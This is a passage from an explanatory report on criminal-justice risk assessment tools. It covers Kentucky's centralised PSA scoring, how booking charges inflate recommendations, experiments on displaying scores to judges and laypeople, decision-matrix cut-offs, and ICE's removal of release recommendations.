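Kentucky limits local discretion over the score by having the state-run call centres that Riley describes, instead of local staff, score the PSA for every county. According to APPR's *Bringing Pretrial Assessment to Rural Areas*, the state set up a separate division for this in 2017, with four coordinators and 54 specialists who cover the state around the clock. When police arrest someone, the charging documents enter a queue that sorts cases by priority. A specialist then searches the person's criminal history, completes the PSA and returns it to a system that judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers can read.

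This arrangement removes several of the problems in Virginia. Jail staff can't block a score that needs no interview, and the PSA has no questions about employment or drugs for officers to interpret. A single division is also easier to supervise and to train in consistent scoring. A Kentucky supervisor quoted by APPR claims quality, accuracy and efficiency have all improved, but the article gives no supporting figures.

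Scoring defendants without interviews can also save money. Interviewing them and checking their answers is expensive, and the National Institute of Corrections' *LJAF Research Report* cites this cost as the reason so few jurisdictions, an estimated 10% or fewer, used pretrial tools before the PSA. In Montana, one coordinator and two processors in Helena scored the PSA for all five counties in the state's pilot.

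Riley sees harms to workers, who have less autonomy and are watched more closely, and to defendants whose cases are unlike those in the tool's data, for whom an officer's judgement may be most useful. The tool can also miss relevant personal facts. Shameka Parrish-Wright, who managed the Bail Project's work in Kentucky, pointed out in The Intercept (2020) that the algorithm would not show that some homeless clients return to court because the organisation helps them. But an interview-based tool can easily be worse for the same people. On Kentucky's earlier checklist, the lack of a settled address counted against them, whereas the PSA does not use information about housing.

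Officers also keep much of their influence under central scoring. Darcy (2026) explains in *Kentucky Pretrial Services Overview* that local specialists still interview defendants and present their cases to judges, and that for some hearings they tailor the information to the judge's preferences. The state's Supreme Court directs pretrial officers to report on matters such as finances, past conduct and drug or alcohol abuse. Riley argues that officers can persuade a judge to depart from the recommendation by choosing which facts to highlight in these reports. The interview also still has legal weight, because the state's statute on release and bail options, quoted in a Kentucky Court of Justice presentation, defines a "verified and eligible defendant" as one whom pretrial services can interview, assess and identify.

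Since January 2017, a mandatory protocol from Kentucky's Supreme Court has let pretrial services staff release low- and moderate-risk people charged with nonviolent, nonsexual misdemeanors without calling a judge. Accurate scoring is particularly important here because a person scored too high loses the chance of automatic release, and no judge reviews the case of a person scored too low.

Virginia is now also moving to a risk tool that doesn't require an interview. By April 2024, three of its agencies had replaced the VPRAI with the PSA. They had not previously managed to assess everyone who was eligible, but each reported assessing nearly 100% in fiscal year 2025, according to the department's 2025 report. This supports Riley's account of interviews as a bottleneck, though the figures don't show whether the earlier problem was obstruction by jail staff or an ordinary lack of time. The three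 agencies also replaced the Praxis with a matrix that proposes conditions of release but doesn't recommend whether to release or detain, so their officers no longer have a tool's detention recommendation to override. But state law still requires officers to interview defendants and make recommendations to the court, so they will keep some of their influence. The department expects to complete the change statewide by the end of 2028.

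### Charges that police book and courts later drop

Even when a central office checks a person's record carefully, it can start from a doubtful charge. Police choose the booking charges with almost no oversight. A PSA report uses those charges because it is supposed to be ready within 24 hours, and prosecutors typically take about 48 hours to decide which charges to file.

Lum, Boudin and Price (2020), in *The impact of overbooking on a pre-trial risk assessment tool*, measured how much this mattered in San Francisco. The city adopted the PSA in May 2016, and California Policy Lab's *Validation of the Public Safety Assessment in San Francisco* describes how the courts, sheriff and district attorney helped to write the local decision matrix. Of the PSA's three predictions, only the violence flag depends on the current charge. But San Francisco's rules also used the charge to change the recommendation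 directly:

- Robbery, carjacking, felony domestic violence and several other charges led automatically to "Release Not Recommended", the strictest of four levels. A violent charge combined with the violence flag did the same.
- Charges on a second list, including arson and misdemeanor domestic violence, raised the recommendation by one level. So did the violence flag when the current charge was not violent.

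The public defender's office supplied 2,450 scanned assessments of its clients from mid-2016 to mid-2017. After removing duplicates and records that were incomplete or had no match in the court data, Lum and colleagues had 1,916. They wrote code to reproduce the recommendations, and its results matched the original forms 97.4% of the time. Nearly all the mismatches were in one cell of the matrix that required an extra judgement, where staff may have interpreted the rule differently. They then reran the code using only the charges that ended in conviction, for the 88.3% of cases in which every charge had an outcome.

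| Result | With the booking charges | With conviction charges only |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic "Release Not Recommended" | 29.4% | 8.7% |
| Charge or flag that raises the recommendation one level | 23.7% | 9.1% |
| Violence flag | 20.2% | 9.3% |
| Average recommendation (1 = least strict, 4 = strictest) | 3.0 | 2.5 |

In 27.4% of cases, charges that did not lead to conviction made the recommendation stricter. This figure is best read as a measure of how much the recommendations depended on unproven charges. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG, 2020), where Lum and Price worked, took it to mean that police fairly often book people on charges that the facts do not support, but the data do not establish that. Prosecutors may drop a well-founded charge as part of a plea deal, and the study's method also ignores guilty pleas to charges from other cases. When the researchers excluded cases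 in which the person pleaded guilty only to other charges, the figures were lower, though the pattern was the same. The method could also miss some unsupported charges, because an inflated booking charge can carry through to the plea and then look justified.

The results by race show how a matrix can hide a disparity. Unproven charges triggered an automatic "Release Not Recommended" for 24.5% of Black defendants and 18.1% of others, but the share who received a stricter recommendation was almost the same, at 27.2% and 27.5%. A larger share of Black defendants already had one of the two strictest recommendations before the charge rules applied, so an exclusion often could not make the recommendation stricter. Lum and colleagues warn that making a county's matrix more lenient could expose a racial gap that the old matrix had concealed. Judges might also react to the exclusion or the flag itself,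 since both appeared on the form, but the study had no data on judges' decisions.

These rules would also let police manipulate the recommendation, because an officer who wanted someone held could choose the more serious of two plausible charges. Lum and colleagues present this as a possibility and have no evidence that it happened. They suggest tracking how often officers choose the more serious of two similar charges, and checking whether particular officers' bookings repeatedly lead to unfairly strict recommendations. Involving a defence advocate earlier might also help, but the police report usually does not exist yet when staff run the PSA, so the advocate would have little basis for challenging the charge.

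## Does the way a score is displayed change decisions?

Once staff have entered the data, a judge or officer sees the result on a form or screen. Whoever designs that display has to settle several things:

- whether to show a number, a probability or a label such as "high"
- where to put the cut-offs between levels, and whether to colour them
- whether to state how uncertain the prediction is
- whether to explain how the tool reached it
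- whether users see the score straight away or make their own judgement first

Researchers have mostly tested ways of displaying scores on people recruited online. Most participants had to predict what a defendant would do, which is only part of what a judge decides.

### What does seeing a number add?

The simplest comparison is between people who see a prediction and people who don't. Green and Chen made it in the experiment with 554 laypeople described earlier, where the model's prediction appeared as a percentage. Participants earned more for better forecasts, with a reward of 1 − (forecast − outcome)² for each. The outcome was 1 if the defendant missed court or had a new arrest, and 0 otherwise, so a forecast of 30% earned 0.91 if the outcome was 0 and 0.51 if it was 1.

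| | People without the tool | People with the tool | The tool alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.756 | 0.786 | 0.807 |
| False positives (forecasts past a 50% threshold for defendants who did neither) | 17.7% | 14.8% | 10.1% |

People made better forecasts when they saw the model's risk estimate, but they still did worse than the model alone. On average, their forecasts moved 61% of the way from the unaided group's estimate to the model's. For example, if the unaided group put a defendant's risk at 30% and the model put it at 50%, people who saw the model's estimate would typically settle near 42%. Only 23.7% of them beat the model over their 25 cases.

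The experiment's design made this result more likely. The defendants' profiles contained the five facts that the model used, plus race and gender, so participants had little useful information that the model lacked. A judge who has read the police report and heard from a defence lawyer might have better grounds for departing from a score.

Participants were also poor judges of their own accuracy and the model's. Those who expressed more confidence in their forecasts did worse, and participants' opinions of the model's accuracy had no clear relationship to its actual accuracy on their cases. This is unsurprising, since nobody told them what the defendants went on to do.

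The experiment's racial disparities, described earlier, seem to have had two sources. When the model's figure was higher than people's unaided estimates, it had a stronger upward influence on forecasts for Black defendants, even after Green and Chen controlled for criminal record. Participants also went above the model's figure more often for defendants with prior arrests, convictions and missed hearings. Black defendants had more of these on average, but race itself did not explain why participants went higher. The model had already counted those facts, so participants were counting them twice.

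### Five ways to present the same prediction

A better display might prevent some of these mistakes. Green and Chen's *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019) compared five display formats with having no tool. In the bail part, 1,156 participants each made forecasts for 40 defendants. Another 732 did the same for loan applicants who might default.

| Format | What participants saw | Accuracy compared with no tool |
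|---|---|---|
| Number only | The profile and the model's percentage | Better |
| Pre-filled answer | The same, with the model's figure already selected as the answer | Better |
| Judging first | The profile alone, then the model's percentage and a chance to revise | Better, and the best of the five |
| Explanation | The percentage and a list of the facts that notably raised or lowered it | Better |
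| Feedback | The percentage, then the actual outcome after each forecast | No reliable difference |

Participants made the best decisions about both bail and loans when they judged each case before seeing the score. This order makes people consider the case before they can rely on the score, but the improvement might also come from the extra time participants spent answering every question twice. The approach would be hard to fit into a bail hearing that lasts a few minutes. Courts would also have to change when judges receive the report, which now typically arrives with the score on it.

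Seeing the score first may not do much harm. Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, asked laypeople to predict rearrests and found that they did not anchor on the tool's predictions, meaning they did not stay too close to the first figure they saw.

The feedback result is puzzling because knowing the outcomes ought to help people learn. In a 2018 study by Dressel and Farid, laypeople with no tool predicted reoffending better than COMPAS did, but they learned the outcome after every case. When later researchers removed the feedback, people did worse than the tool. In Green and Chen's experiment, feedback might have distracted people who already had a good estimate. For example, if a defendant with a 20% risk is arrested, the prediction looks wrong even when it was sound.

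The format made little difference to the other problems. With all five formats, participants failed to judge their own accuracy or the model's, and they relied on the model no more when it performed well than when it performed badly. They also continued to respond differently to Black and white defendants. Green and Chen had hoped the explanation would stop people from counting the same facts twice, but it did not remove this racial bias.

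### Labels, numbers and cut-offs

*A Comparative User Study of Human Predictions in Algorithm-Supported Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Portela, Castillo and colleagues, 2022) reports that forensic clinicians prefer labels such as "high risk" to numbers, although numbers led to more accurate predictions in an earlier experiment. Professionals also disagree about where one category ends and the next begins. Numbers can mislead too, since people in one study thought the risk of violence was higher when they read it as a frequency, such as 20 out of 100, than as a percentage.

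Portela and colleagues ran tests with a new version of RisCanvi, the tool the Catalan Justice Department uses to assess prisoners. Professionals complete its 43 items from records and interviews, and 23 of those items are used to predict violent reoffending. The researchers replaced the official integer weights with a logistic regression, which raised the AUC from 0.72 to 0.76. Participants predicted the outcome for 11 partly synthetic cases. Those in the test groups made a prediction, saw the tool's, and could then revise their own.

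In the first round, some of the 247 online participants saw only a label and others saw a label and a number. Their revised predictions were about equally accurate, with AUCs of 0.62 and 0.61. This is only weak evidence that the format doesn't matter, because the tool's own AUC on these cases happened to be just 0.61. Participants were already close to that before they saw its predictions, so no display could have helped them much.

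The researchers then swapped two of the cases, which brought the tool's AUC to 0.75, and recruited another 146 people. This time they compared an absolute scale, which gives the probability of reoffending, with a relative scale, which shows where a person ranks among other prisoners. The two can give very different impressions because, if reoffending is rare, a prisoner with a 20% chance of it may still rank above most others.

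Participants' AUC rose from 0.58 to 0.67 after they saw the prediction on the absolute scale, and from 0.61 to 0.62 after they saw it on the relative scale. The difference between the scales was not statistically significant, but the absolute scale is probably the safer choice because it shows how likely the outcome is. The follow-up focus groups don't settle the question, since the paper reports a general preference for the relative scale in one place and a preference among professionals for the absolute scale in another.

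The study also found possible drawbacks to asking people to judge before they see the tool's prediction. In their initial predictions, participants on the absolute scale did worse than a control group that never saw the tool's predictions (0.58 against 0.65). Portela and colleagues suggest that these participants made less effort because they knew help was coming, but the control group had only 17 members, so the difference could be due to chance. Over successive cases, participants' initial predictions moved closer to the tool's. Judges who use a tool every day might similarly learn to guess its score, which would make their first judgement less independent than it looks.

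A third group, of 54 people, took the test used in the second round. About half were data scientists, and the rest had a background in criminology, psychology or prison work, including staff who use RisCanvi. These specialists revised 37% of their predictions after seeing the tool's, compared with 26% for online participants and 13% for data scientists. In the focus groups, data scientists described moving their predictions halfway towards the tool's when they disagreed with it. The specialists sometimes did this too, but kept their own answer when they felt sure of it.

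The two kinds of expert also disagreed about what counts as high risk. The specialists regarded a risk above 30% as high, while some of the data scientists did not consider even 50% high. A designer who labels a score "high" makes that decision for every reader, while one who prints only "35%" leaves it to each judge. Printing both the label and the percentage would at least let the judge see what the designer counts as high.

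Cut-offs can also give two people with nearly identical risks different labels. Some evidence suggests that judges respond to the label itself. Green and Chen cite an analysis of Broward County, Florida, where crossing into a higher category brought harsher treatment for Black defendants than for white ones.

Colours might strengthen such effects. New Jersey's decision matrix for the PSA runs from green for the least restrictive recommendation to red for the most restrictive. A judge might read red as a warning about the person, even when the person's risk is well below 50%. This is a guess, but a court could test it cheaply by giving judges the same cases in colour and in black and white.

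There is also little evidence on whether showing a score's uncertainty changes decisions. Pennsylvania's parole board saw reliability ratings with its forecasts, but Berk did not test the effect of the ratings separately. Green and Chen's participants were bad at adjusting their reliance to the model's accuracy, which suggests that printing a range such as "30 to 90%" might not be enough.

### When a score changes how much risk matters

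All of these experiments tested whether people predict better with a tool. A judge also has to weigh the risk against the harm of jailing someone who has not been convicted. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2021) tested whether seeing a score affects how people weigh the risk against that harm.

Green and Chen recruited 2,140 laypeople and assigned 1,040 to bail cases and 1,100 to applications for government home improvement loans. Within each setting, half saw a risk percentage from a model and half did not. In each half, three-quarters made decisions, such as whether to release or detain, and the rest estimated risk. No one did both, because making an estimate would have drawn attention to risk. To measure the risk that decision-makers perceived, Green and Chen used the average estimate for each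 defendant, with separate averages for people who saw the model's figure and people who did not.

They then fitted this equation, with adjustments for differences between participants, between defendants and over the course of the task:

*log-odds of detention = a + b × perceived risk + c × tool shown + d × (perceived risk × tool shown)*

If a tool changes only people's estimates of risk, *c* and *d* should both be zero, because people who perceive the same risk should be equally likely to detain with or without the tool. A positive *c* means people with the tool are harsher at every level of risk, and a positive *d* means their decisions respond more sharply as risk rises.

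The tool made participants' predictions more accurate in both settings, but it also changed their decisions in ways that better predictions could not explain. In the bail cases, participants became more sensitive to increases in risk. In the loan cases, they became more cautious at every level of risk. Green and Chen used simulations to compare these results with what would have happened if the tool had improved predictions without changing how participants weighed risk. The change in weighing increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9% and reduced government lending by 8.3%. According to Government Technology, a trade publication, participants did not seem to realise that their thinking had changed.

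An invented example shows how this can widen a gap between groups. Suppose 60 of 100 people in one group have a risk of 50%, and the other 40 have a risk of 20%. In a second group of 100, 40 people have the higher risk and 60 have the lower. If judges detain 40% of the higher-risk people and 20% of the lower-risk people, they detain 32 people from the first group and 28 from the second. If a tool makes the judges more sensitive to risk, and they now detain 50% and 15%, the numbers become 36 and 29. The gap grows from four people to seven, even though the judges know each person's risk perfectly and treat people with the same risk alike.

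A number on a form would change bail policy by leading judges to give risk more weight, although nobody decided that they should. A legislature that wanted stricter bail decisions could debate the matter and pass a law. Some people would still defend the change, since courts adopt risk tools partly to concentrate detention on those most likely to miss court or be arrested, and judges might have been giving risk too little weight before.

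The bail result may also have a statistical explanation. People who all see the same figure probably disagree less about how risky a given defendant is than people without a tool, so their decisions will follow their group's average estimate more closely. This could look like greater sensitivity to risk. It would not so easily explain the loan result, where people became more cautious at all levels of risk.

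### Explaining the score to judges

One popular idea for improving displays is to show how the score would change if one fact about the person were different, which researchers call a counterfactual explanation. For the hypothetical shoplifter described earlier, the display might show that his new-arrest score would be lower if he were a year older. A judge who saw that one year of age changed the score might reasonably trust it less.

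Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022), in *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, studied eight sitting judges from two states, all in districts that use the PSA. Each judge talked through realistic bail cases over video, between four and five on average. For each case, they read the PSA report and made a decision. They then saw which single changes would have made the recommendation more or less restrictive, and could revise their decision.

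At first, the judges took the hypothetical changes as facts. One believed that the defendant now had one missed hearing instead of two. Others couldn't understand how the same person could have changed in ways that made the recommendation both stricter and more lenient. The researchers gave the last four judges a longer, interactive introduction. Nearly all of them could then explain the idea, but still had the same trouble during the cases.

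When the researchers clarified that the changes were hypothetical, the judges generally ignored them, because their job was to decide about the actual defendant. Only one judge could imagine using them, for instance to question the tool if a small change moved the recommendation by several steps. Yacoby and colleagues think legal training explains much of this. Lawyers often ask what would have happened if a person had acted differently, but the explanations described how a formula would respond to a different person.

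Eight judges are too few to establish how common the mistake is, but it would be serious even if it were rare. A judge could jail someone because of a conviction that exists only in an explanation of the score. A court should at least watch some of its own judges use a display like this before adding it to real case files.

In the sessions, several judges reading an ordinary PSA report cared more about the charge and the individual risk factors than about the scores. One judge described accepting the recommendation when the score was at either end of the scale, and going back to the individual factors when it was 3, 4 or 5. Another thought that the score for new criminal activity described the current charge rather than predicting a future arrest, a mistake that plainer wording might have prevented.

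### Do judges react like online participants?

Green and Chen acknowledge that experiments on laypeople do not show how judges behave in court, but they give reasons to expect similarities. Earlier research found that judges have many of the same cognitive and racial biases as other people, and the racial patterns in the lay experiments resemble those in courts that use risk tools. Green and Chen also describe an experiment in which 340 judges made simulated sentencing decisions. Seeing a risk assessment made the judges more likely to incarcerate a poor defendant and less likely to incarcerate a better-off one. The experiment shows that a score changed judges' decisions, but not whether it changed their estimates of the risk or the weight they gave to risk.

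In the Catalan study, by contrast, data scientists and specialists were more accurate than the online participants, even before seeing the tool's predictions. Portela and colleagues conclude that researchers should not treat crowdworkers as substitutes for professionals. However, their specialist group was small and was not made up of judges.

Judges also have different incentives from online participants, who lose only a few cents for a bad forecast. A judge may face public criticism if someone they release commits a violent crime. This could make judges react more strongly to a high score than laypeople do, but judges have experience and far more information about the case, which could make them react less. The lay experiments are useful for finding problems that courts should look for, but their percentages are not good estimates of what would happen in court.

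Experiments also screen out people who don't pay attention, whereas in a courthouse a judge may never look at the score. Green and Chen, for example, excluded participants who failed attention checks or needed too many attempts to pass a comprehension test.

### A sentencing tool that showed judges no score

Pennsylvania's Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument is an extreme case of this. In 2010 the state legislature ordered a risk tool for sentencing, and the Pennsylvania Sentencing Commission introduced one in July 2020. It uses facts such as age, gender and prior convictions to predict whether a person will be convicted again within three years of release. Points for these facts add up to a score from 0 to 18, which places the person in a low, typical or high risk category.

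Pruss (2023), in *Ghosting the Machine*, reports that the judge sees only a small text box on the sentencing guideline form. It reads "Additional Information" if the person's risk is low or high, and "NA" if it is in between. "Additional Information" is meant to prompt the judge to order a presentence investigation report, a background report on the defendant that might support an alternative sentence. But the judge cannot tell from the message whether the tool rated the person as low or high risk.

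Pruss interviewed 15 criminal court judges in five counties, as well as probation officers and current and former commission staff. Only two of the judges regularly consulted the tool, and neither could remember it affecting a decision to order a report. Five judges called it "useless" or "worthless". Only 17% of the judges Pruss approached agreed to take part, but those who did were probably more interested in risk tools than their colleagues. The commission's data also showed no change in how often judges ordered reports, so it is fairly safe to conclude that the tool had little effect.

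Pruss identifies three organisational causes for this. Distrust of algorithms does not explain it very well. Some judges worried about racial bias or disliked reducing a person to a number, but most wanted more data at sentencing, and a few were enthusiastic about other risk tools.

Judges already had settled habits about presentence reports. Some ordered them for every trial case, some only for serious ones and some almost never, and none of those interviewed wanted to change. The usefulness of the reports varied by county. In Philadelphia and Allegheny, the two most populous, they contained information that a judge could get by talking to the defendant. A report could take 60 days or more, so a judge who followed the tool's advice for a low-risk person might keep that person in jail while waiting for it. An outside audit had nevertheless projected the tool's effects by assuming that judges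 would always follow its advice.

Another cause was how the commission had changed the tool in response to criticism. Between 2017 and 2019, the commission received more than 100 public testimonies, most of them strongly negative. Many critics feared that the tool would reinforce racial bias, and probation officers objected to the extra work. The commission removed the most controversial parts one at a time, including a display of the person's score and how it compared with other people's. This probably reduced the danger that a high score would lead to a harsher sentence, though one judge pointed out that colleagues who knew the message came from a risk tool might still take it as a warning. The changes also removed most of the information a judge could have used. More than half of the judges told Pruss they would have preferred different information, such as the risk category, the calculation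 behind it or the effect of different sentences on reoffending.

The remaining cause was that judges knew very little about the tool. Several asked Pruss to show them where on the form the message appeared, and one couldn't believe that the county had such a tool and phoned a supervising judge during the interview. Others thought it displayed a risk score, or that they had to do something to generate the result. The commission had planned six months of training, but the pandemic disrupted it. The training might not have reached everyone anyway, since one judge was attending an online education session in the background while talking to Pruss.

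## What does a recommendation add to a score?

Pretrial courts usually give judges a score and a recommendation on the same page, so it is hard to tell which one changes decisions. The best evidence comes from Kentucky, which added recommendations to a score that judges already had, and from US immigration authorities, who deleted one from their software. Both changes altered who went free, and in both cases officials had first decided how much risk was acceptable.

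### A decision matrix from Wisconsin

Dane County, Wisconsin, used a simple decision matrix during the PSA trial described earlier. The judge there mainly chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which lets a person leave jail without paying anything up front. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, set out the rules for this choice:

1. Recommend cash bail if the charge is one of several serious violent offences, if the person arrived by extradition, or if the PSA gives a violence flag.
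2. In all other cases, recommend a signature bond if the missed-court score and the new-arrest score are both 4 or lower.
3. If either score is 5 or 6, recommend cash bail.

The hypothetical 22-year-old shoplifter had a missed-court score of 4, a new-arrest score of 5 and no violence flag, so the county would have recommended cash bail. At 23, his new-arrest score would have been 4, and the county would have recommended a signature bond. Moving the cut-off by one step in either direction also matters:

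| Highest score that still gets a signature bond | Recommendation at 22 (scores 4 and 5) | Recommendation at 23 (scores 4 and 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Cash bail | Cash bail |
| 4 (Dane County's rule) | Cash bail | Signature bond |
| 5 | Signature bond | Signature bond |

Under Virginia's Praxis, a person with 6 points gets a detention recommendation on a firearm charge but a release recommendation on a violent misdemeanor. The predicted risk is the same in both cases, so the officials who wrote the Praxis must have had another reason for the difference, such as a belief that a new offence by the person facing the firearm charge would be worse.

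A county's matrix reflects what *Triage Score* (2026) calls local circumstances and values. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), a later paper on the Dane County trial, mentions a county's resources and its tolerance of misbehaviour, and Yacoby and colleagues add policy goals and statutory requirements. Resources are an odd thing to include, because they have nothing to do with the defendant. A county with too few supervision officers might recommend detention for a defendant whom a richer county would release under supervision, and the judge could not tell this from the report.

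### Why can't the prediction settle the cut-off?

Suppose a tool estimates everyone's risk of a new offence perfectly. Officials still have to decide how bad an offence is compared with jailing someone who has not been convicted. If they think one offence is *u* times as bad as one detention, and detention would prevent the offence, they should recommend detention when:

*risk × u > 1, or equivalently, risk > 1 ÷ u*

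Officials who set *u* at 4 would recommend detention above a risk of 25%, and those who set it at 10 would recommend it above 10%. More data would improve the risk estimate but would not settle the right value of *u*. Real matrices rarely include an explicit value for *u*, although every cut-off implies one.

Kentucky's legislature recommended release without money bail in 90% of cases, though judges had been granting it in only 32%. Albright calculates that recommending it only for defendants with fewer than 4 points on the state's checklist would have matched what judges were already doing. The state instead recommended it for everyone with fewer than 14. With a cut-off of 2, the same predictions would have led to recommendations harsher than existing practice.

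Albright uses Cowgill and Stevenson's term "algorithmic social engineering" for recommendations that designers adjust to reach a policy goal. Somebody has to choose the cut-off, even if the term sounds like an accusation, and an elected legislature that wants fewer people in jail has a better claim to choose it than a software contractor.

### Can trial data produce a better matrix?

Ben-Michael and colleagues tried to improve Dane County's rules without risking a worse result. This is difficult because a matrix always gives the same recommendation to people with the same scores. The county never recommended a signature bond for anyone with a new-arrest score of 5, so nobody knows what would have happened if it had. The trial randomised only whether the judge saw the PSA report, not what the report recommended.

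Their method calculates the range of outcomes consistent with the data, given assumptions about how the effects vary between scores. It then picks the rule that does best under the least favourable outcome in that range. If the range is too wide to show that a change would be safe, the method keeps the existing rule. The researchers mostly used a confidence level of 80%, which is less demanding than the usual 95%.

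They first applied the method to the violence flag, which appears when a person has at least 4 points on the violence scale. They assigned each flag a harm of 1, because a flag can lead to detention, and tried different values for the harm of a new violent crime.

| Cost of a violent crime, compared with a flag | Rule the method chooses | Change in the number of people flagged |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1 but less than 11 times | Flag people with 6 points | 95% fewer |
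| 11 times or more | Flag people with 4 points or more, as now | None |

In Dane County, the flag triggers an automatic recommendation of cash bail. If the flag were only a mark on a form, a violent crime would surely be more than 11 times as bad, which would favour keeping the existing rule. The right ratio is much less obvious if the recommendation often leads to weeks in jail. The researchers also tried assigning the cost to the judge's decision to require cash bail, and looked for better weights for the factors behind the flag. They found no change that was reliably an improvement, because the PSA's effects on judges and defendants were small and uncertain.

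They had no more success with the matrix itself. The trial had used it in 1,544 of 1,891 cases, but some of the most informative groups were tiny. Only three people with a new-arrest score of 3, for example, had received a cash bail recommendation. The method therefore kept the existing matrix, except in the extreme case where the researchers treated a violent crime as no worse than a cash bail recommendation. When they ignored statistical uncertainty, giving more weight to violent crime made the matrix stricter and moved more people with middling scores to cash bail.

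The data also could not show that signature bonds would be safe for people with high scores, because the county had never recommended them for that group. A strict matrix can therefore stay strict because its use never produces the evidence for loosening it. The study evaluated the matrix only by new violent crimes, although the matrix uses scores that predict missed hearings and arrests of any kind.

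### Kentucky adds recommendations to a score

A county's choice of matrix matters only if judges respond to recommendations. Kentucky's June 2011 law is a good test of whether they do, because it added a recommendation for low- and moderate-risk defendants but left the scoring unchanged. The law made no recommendation for high-risk defendants.

Albright studied about 131,000 first bail decisions from March 2011 to mid-2013. The same law had required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanors, which would have changed the mix of people in jail, so Albright left those offences out. The court data included each defendant's risk level and checklist answers but not their points, so Albright reconstructed the points from the answers.

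In one comparison over time, release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points among low- and moderate-risk defendants, from 31% to about 46%. High-risk defendants, who had no recommendation, did not have a similar rise. Albright also found an increase at every point total from 0 to 13. The 46% rate is higher than the statewide peak of 35% given earlier, probably because the two figures count different sets of cases.

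The other comparison covered defendants close to the cut-off between moderate and high risk, which lay between scores of 13 and 14. After the law, release without money bail was 12.7 percentage points more common just below the cut-off than just above it. The recommendation could not explain the whole gap, because judges also heard "moderate" for one group and "high" for the other, and the group above the cut-off included more people with felony convictions. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting the old gap from the new one leaves 6.2 percentage points, an increase of about 40% relative to the 16% release rate among defendants who scored 14.

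### Had judges really been using the risk levels?

The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, and this change could distort both comparisons. If many judges had previously ignored the level, some of the apparent effect of the recommendation would come from judges considering the level for the first time.

No one recorded what officers and judges said on the phone, so Albright looked for indirect evidence of whether judges used the risk levels before the law. She compared cases on either side of the cut-off between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't, because the law treated both levels alike. Before the law, release without money bail was 7.9 percentage points more common just below the cut-off than just above it. After the law, the difference was 9.9 points. If every judge used the levels after the law, the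 ratio of these differences suggests judges used them in about 80% of cases before it.

Albright then corrected the estimate for the remaining 20%:

*effect of the recommendation = 6.2 − 0.20 × effect of hearing "moderate" instead of "high"*

The data give only an upper limit for the label's effect. Even if the label caused the whole 6.5-point gap that existed before the law, its full effect would be 6.5 ÷ 0.80, or about 8.1 points. The recommendation's effect is therefore between 4.6 and 6.2 points, a 30 to 40% increase in release without money bail among defendants near the cut-off.

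This range understates the uncertainty because it allows for the problem with the labels but not for chance variation, and Albright had less than three months of data from before the law. It also assumes that judges had used the levels equally often at both cut-offs.

A simpler check supports the main result without these assumptions. Albright looked at people arrested for misdemeanors who had no points on the checklist. A judge could see that these people were low risk and would learn almost nothing from being told so. Release without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points for this group, from 66%, and better information is unlikely to have caused the increase.

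### Better information or less blame?

There are two main theories of how a recommendation might work. It could give judges information about risk, or it could change what happens to them when a decision goes wrong. Albright compares the theories with a model in which a judge requires money bail when:

*chance of misconduct × blame for misconduct > chance that money bail leads to jail × cost of jailing*

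Here, misconduct means missing court or being arrested again. The model assumes that judges care only about their reputations and that nobody blames a judge who set money bail if the defendant later commits a crime. Most judges probably care about other things too, but the argument holds as long as blame has some influence on them.

If recommendations affect judges only by giving them information, they can change only the judge's estimate of the chance of misconduct. Kentucky's judges already had the risk levels, so the new recommendations should have made no difference. If recommendations instead shield judges from blame, judges should have become more lenient towards low- and moderate-risk defendants, because they could now say they had followed the legislature's advice. Their treatment of high-risk defendants should have stayed the same.

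Suppose a judge rates the blame for misconduct at 10 and the cost of jailing someone at 2, and 60% of people with money bail stay in jail. The judge will require money bail when the chance of misconduct is above 12%, because at 12% the expected blame (0.12 × 10) equals the expected cost of jailing (0.60 × 2). If a recommendation to release lowers the blame to 6, the threshold rises to 20%. The judge now releases people with a risk between 12% and 20% without money bail, although the judge's estimate of their risk has not changed.

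The Kentucky results fit the blame theory on both counts. Albright also cites New York City, where judges routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, another of Albright's examples, the district attorney faced calls for his removal after a man released on low bail went on to kill, and part of the criticism was that the bail didn't fit the man's risk assessment. If judges face similar criticism, a recommendation to detain could make release riskier for them than having no recommendation.

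However, the data are stronger evidence against the information theory than for the blame theory. Judges might follow a recommendation because they respect the legislature, or because it is slightly easier than giving a reason for an override. Albright claims only that the results are consistent with lower blame. A more direct test would be whether judges who face an election soon respond more strongly than judges who don't.

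Albright describes a 2022 mathematical model of the same idea by McLaughlin and Spiess, in which a recommendation can change a decision-maker's preferences as well as beliefs. This could be useful where judges and the public disagree about how serious different mistakes are. A judge who is too afraid of criticism might jail harmless people, and a recommendation to release them could offset that fear.

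But the same mechanism would also protect judges from blame for following a bad recommendation. Albright cites Bushway, Owens and Piehl's study of sentencing guidelines, which recommend a range of punishments for each case. Officials sometimes miscalculated the recommendation, and judges' sentences tended to move in the direction of the error.

### An immigration tool that stopped recommending release

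US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) ran something close to the reverse of Kentucky's experiment. ICE detains people while the government decides whether to deport them. This detention is civil, so its legal purpose is to make sure people attend their hearings and to protect the public, not to punish them. An ICE officer first decides whether to detain someone, and a supervisor reviews that decision.

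Since 2012, officers have used the Risk Classification Assessment, which the Obama administration introduced partly to reduce detention. Koulish and Evans (2021) explain in *Punishing with Impunity* that it combines database records with an interview and rates each person's flight risk and danger to the public as low, medium or high. It originally gave one of four recommendations: detain without bond, detain but allow release on a bond of a given amount, refer the case to a supervisor, or release.

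ICE then removed the tool's more lenient recommendations. According to an analysis of the agency's data published by the NYCLU (2020), a civil liberties group in New York, it removed bond in about February 2015 and release in about June 2017. After that, the tool could recommend only detention or referral to a supervisor, even for someone it rated low on both kinds of risk.

Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, measured the effect of the 2017 change by looking for a sudden break in decisions on June 5, the day it took effect. The people ICE arrested just before and just after that date were probably similar. Releases, including those on bond, fell from around 10% of decisions to around 5%.

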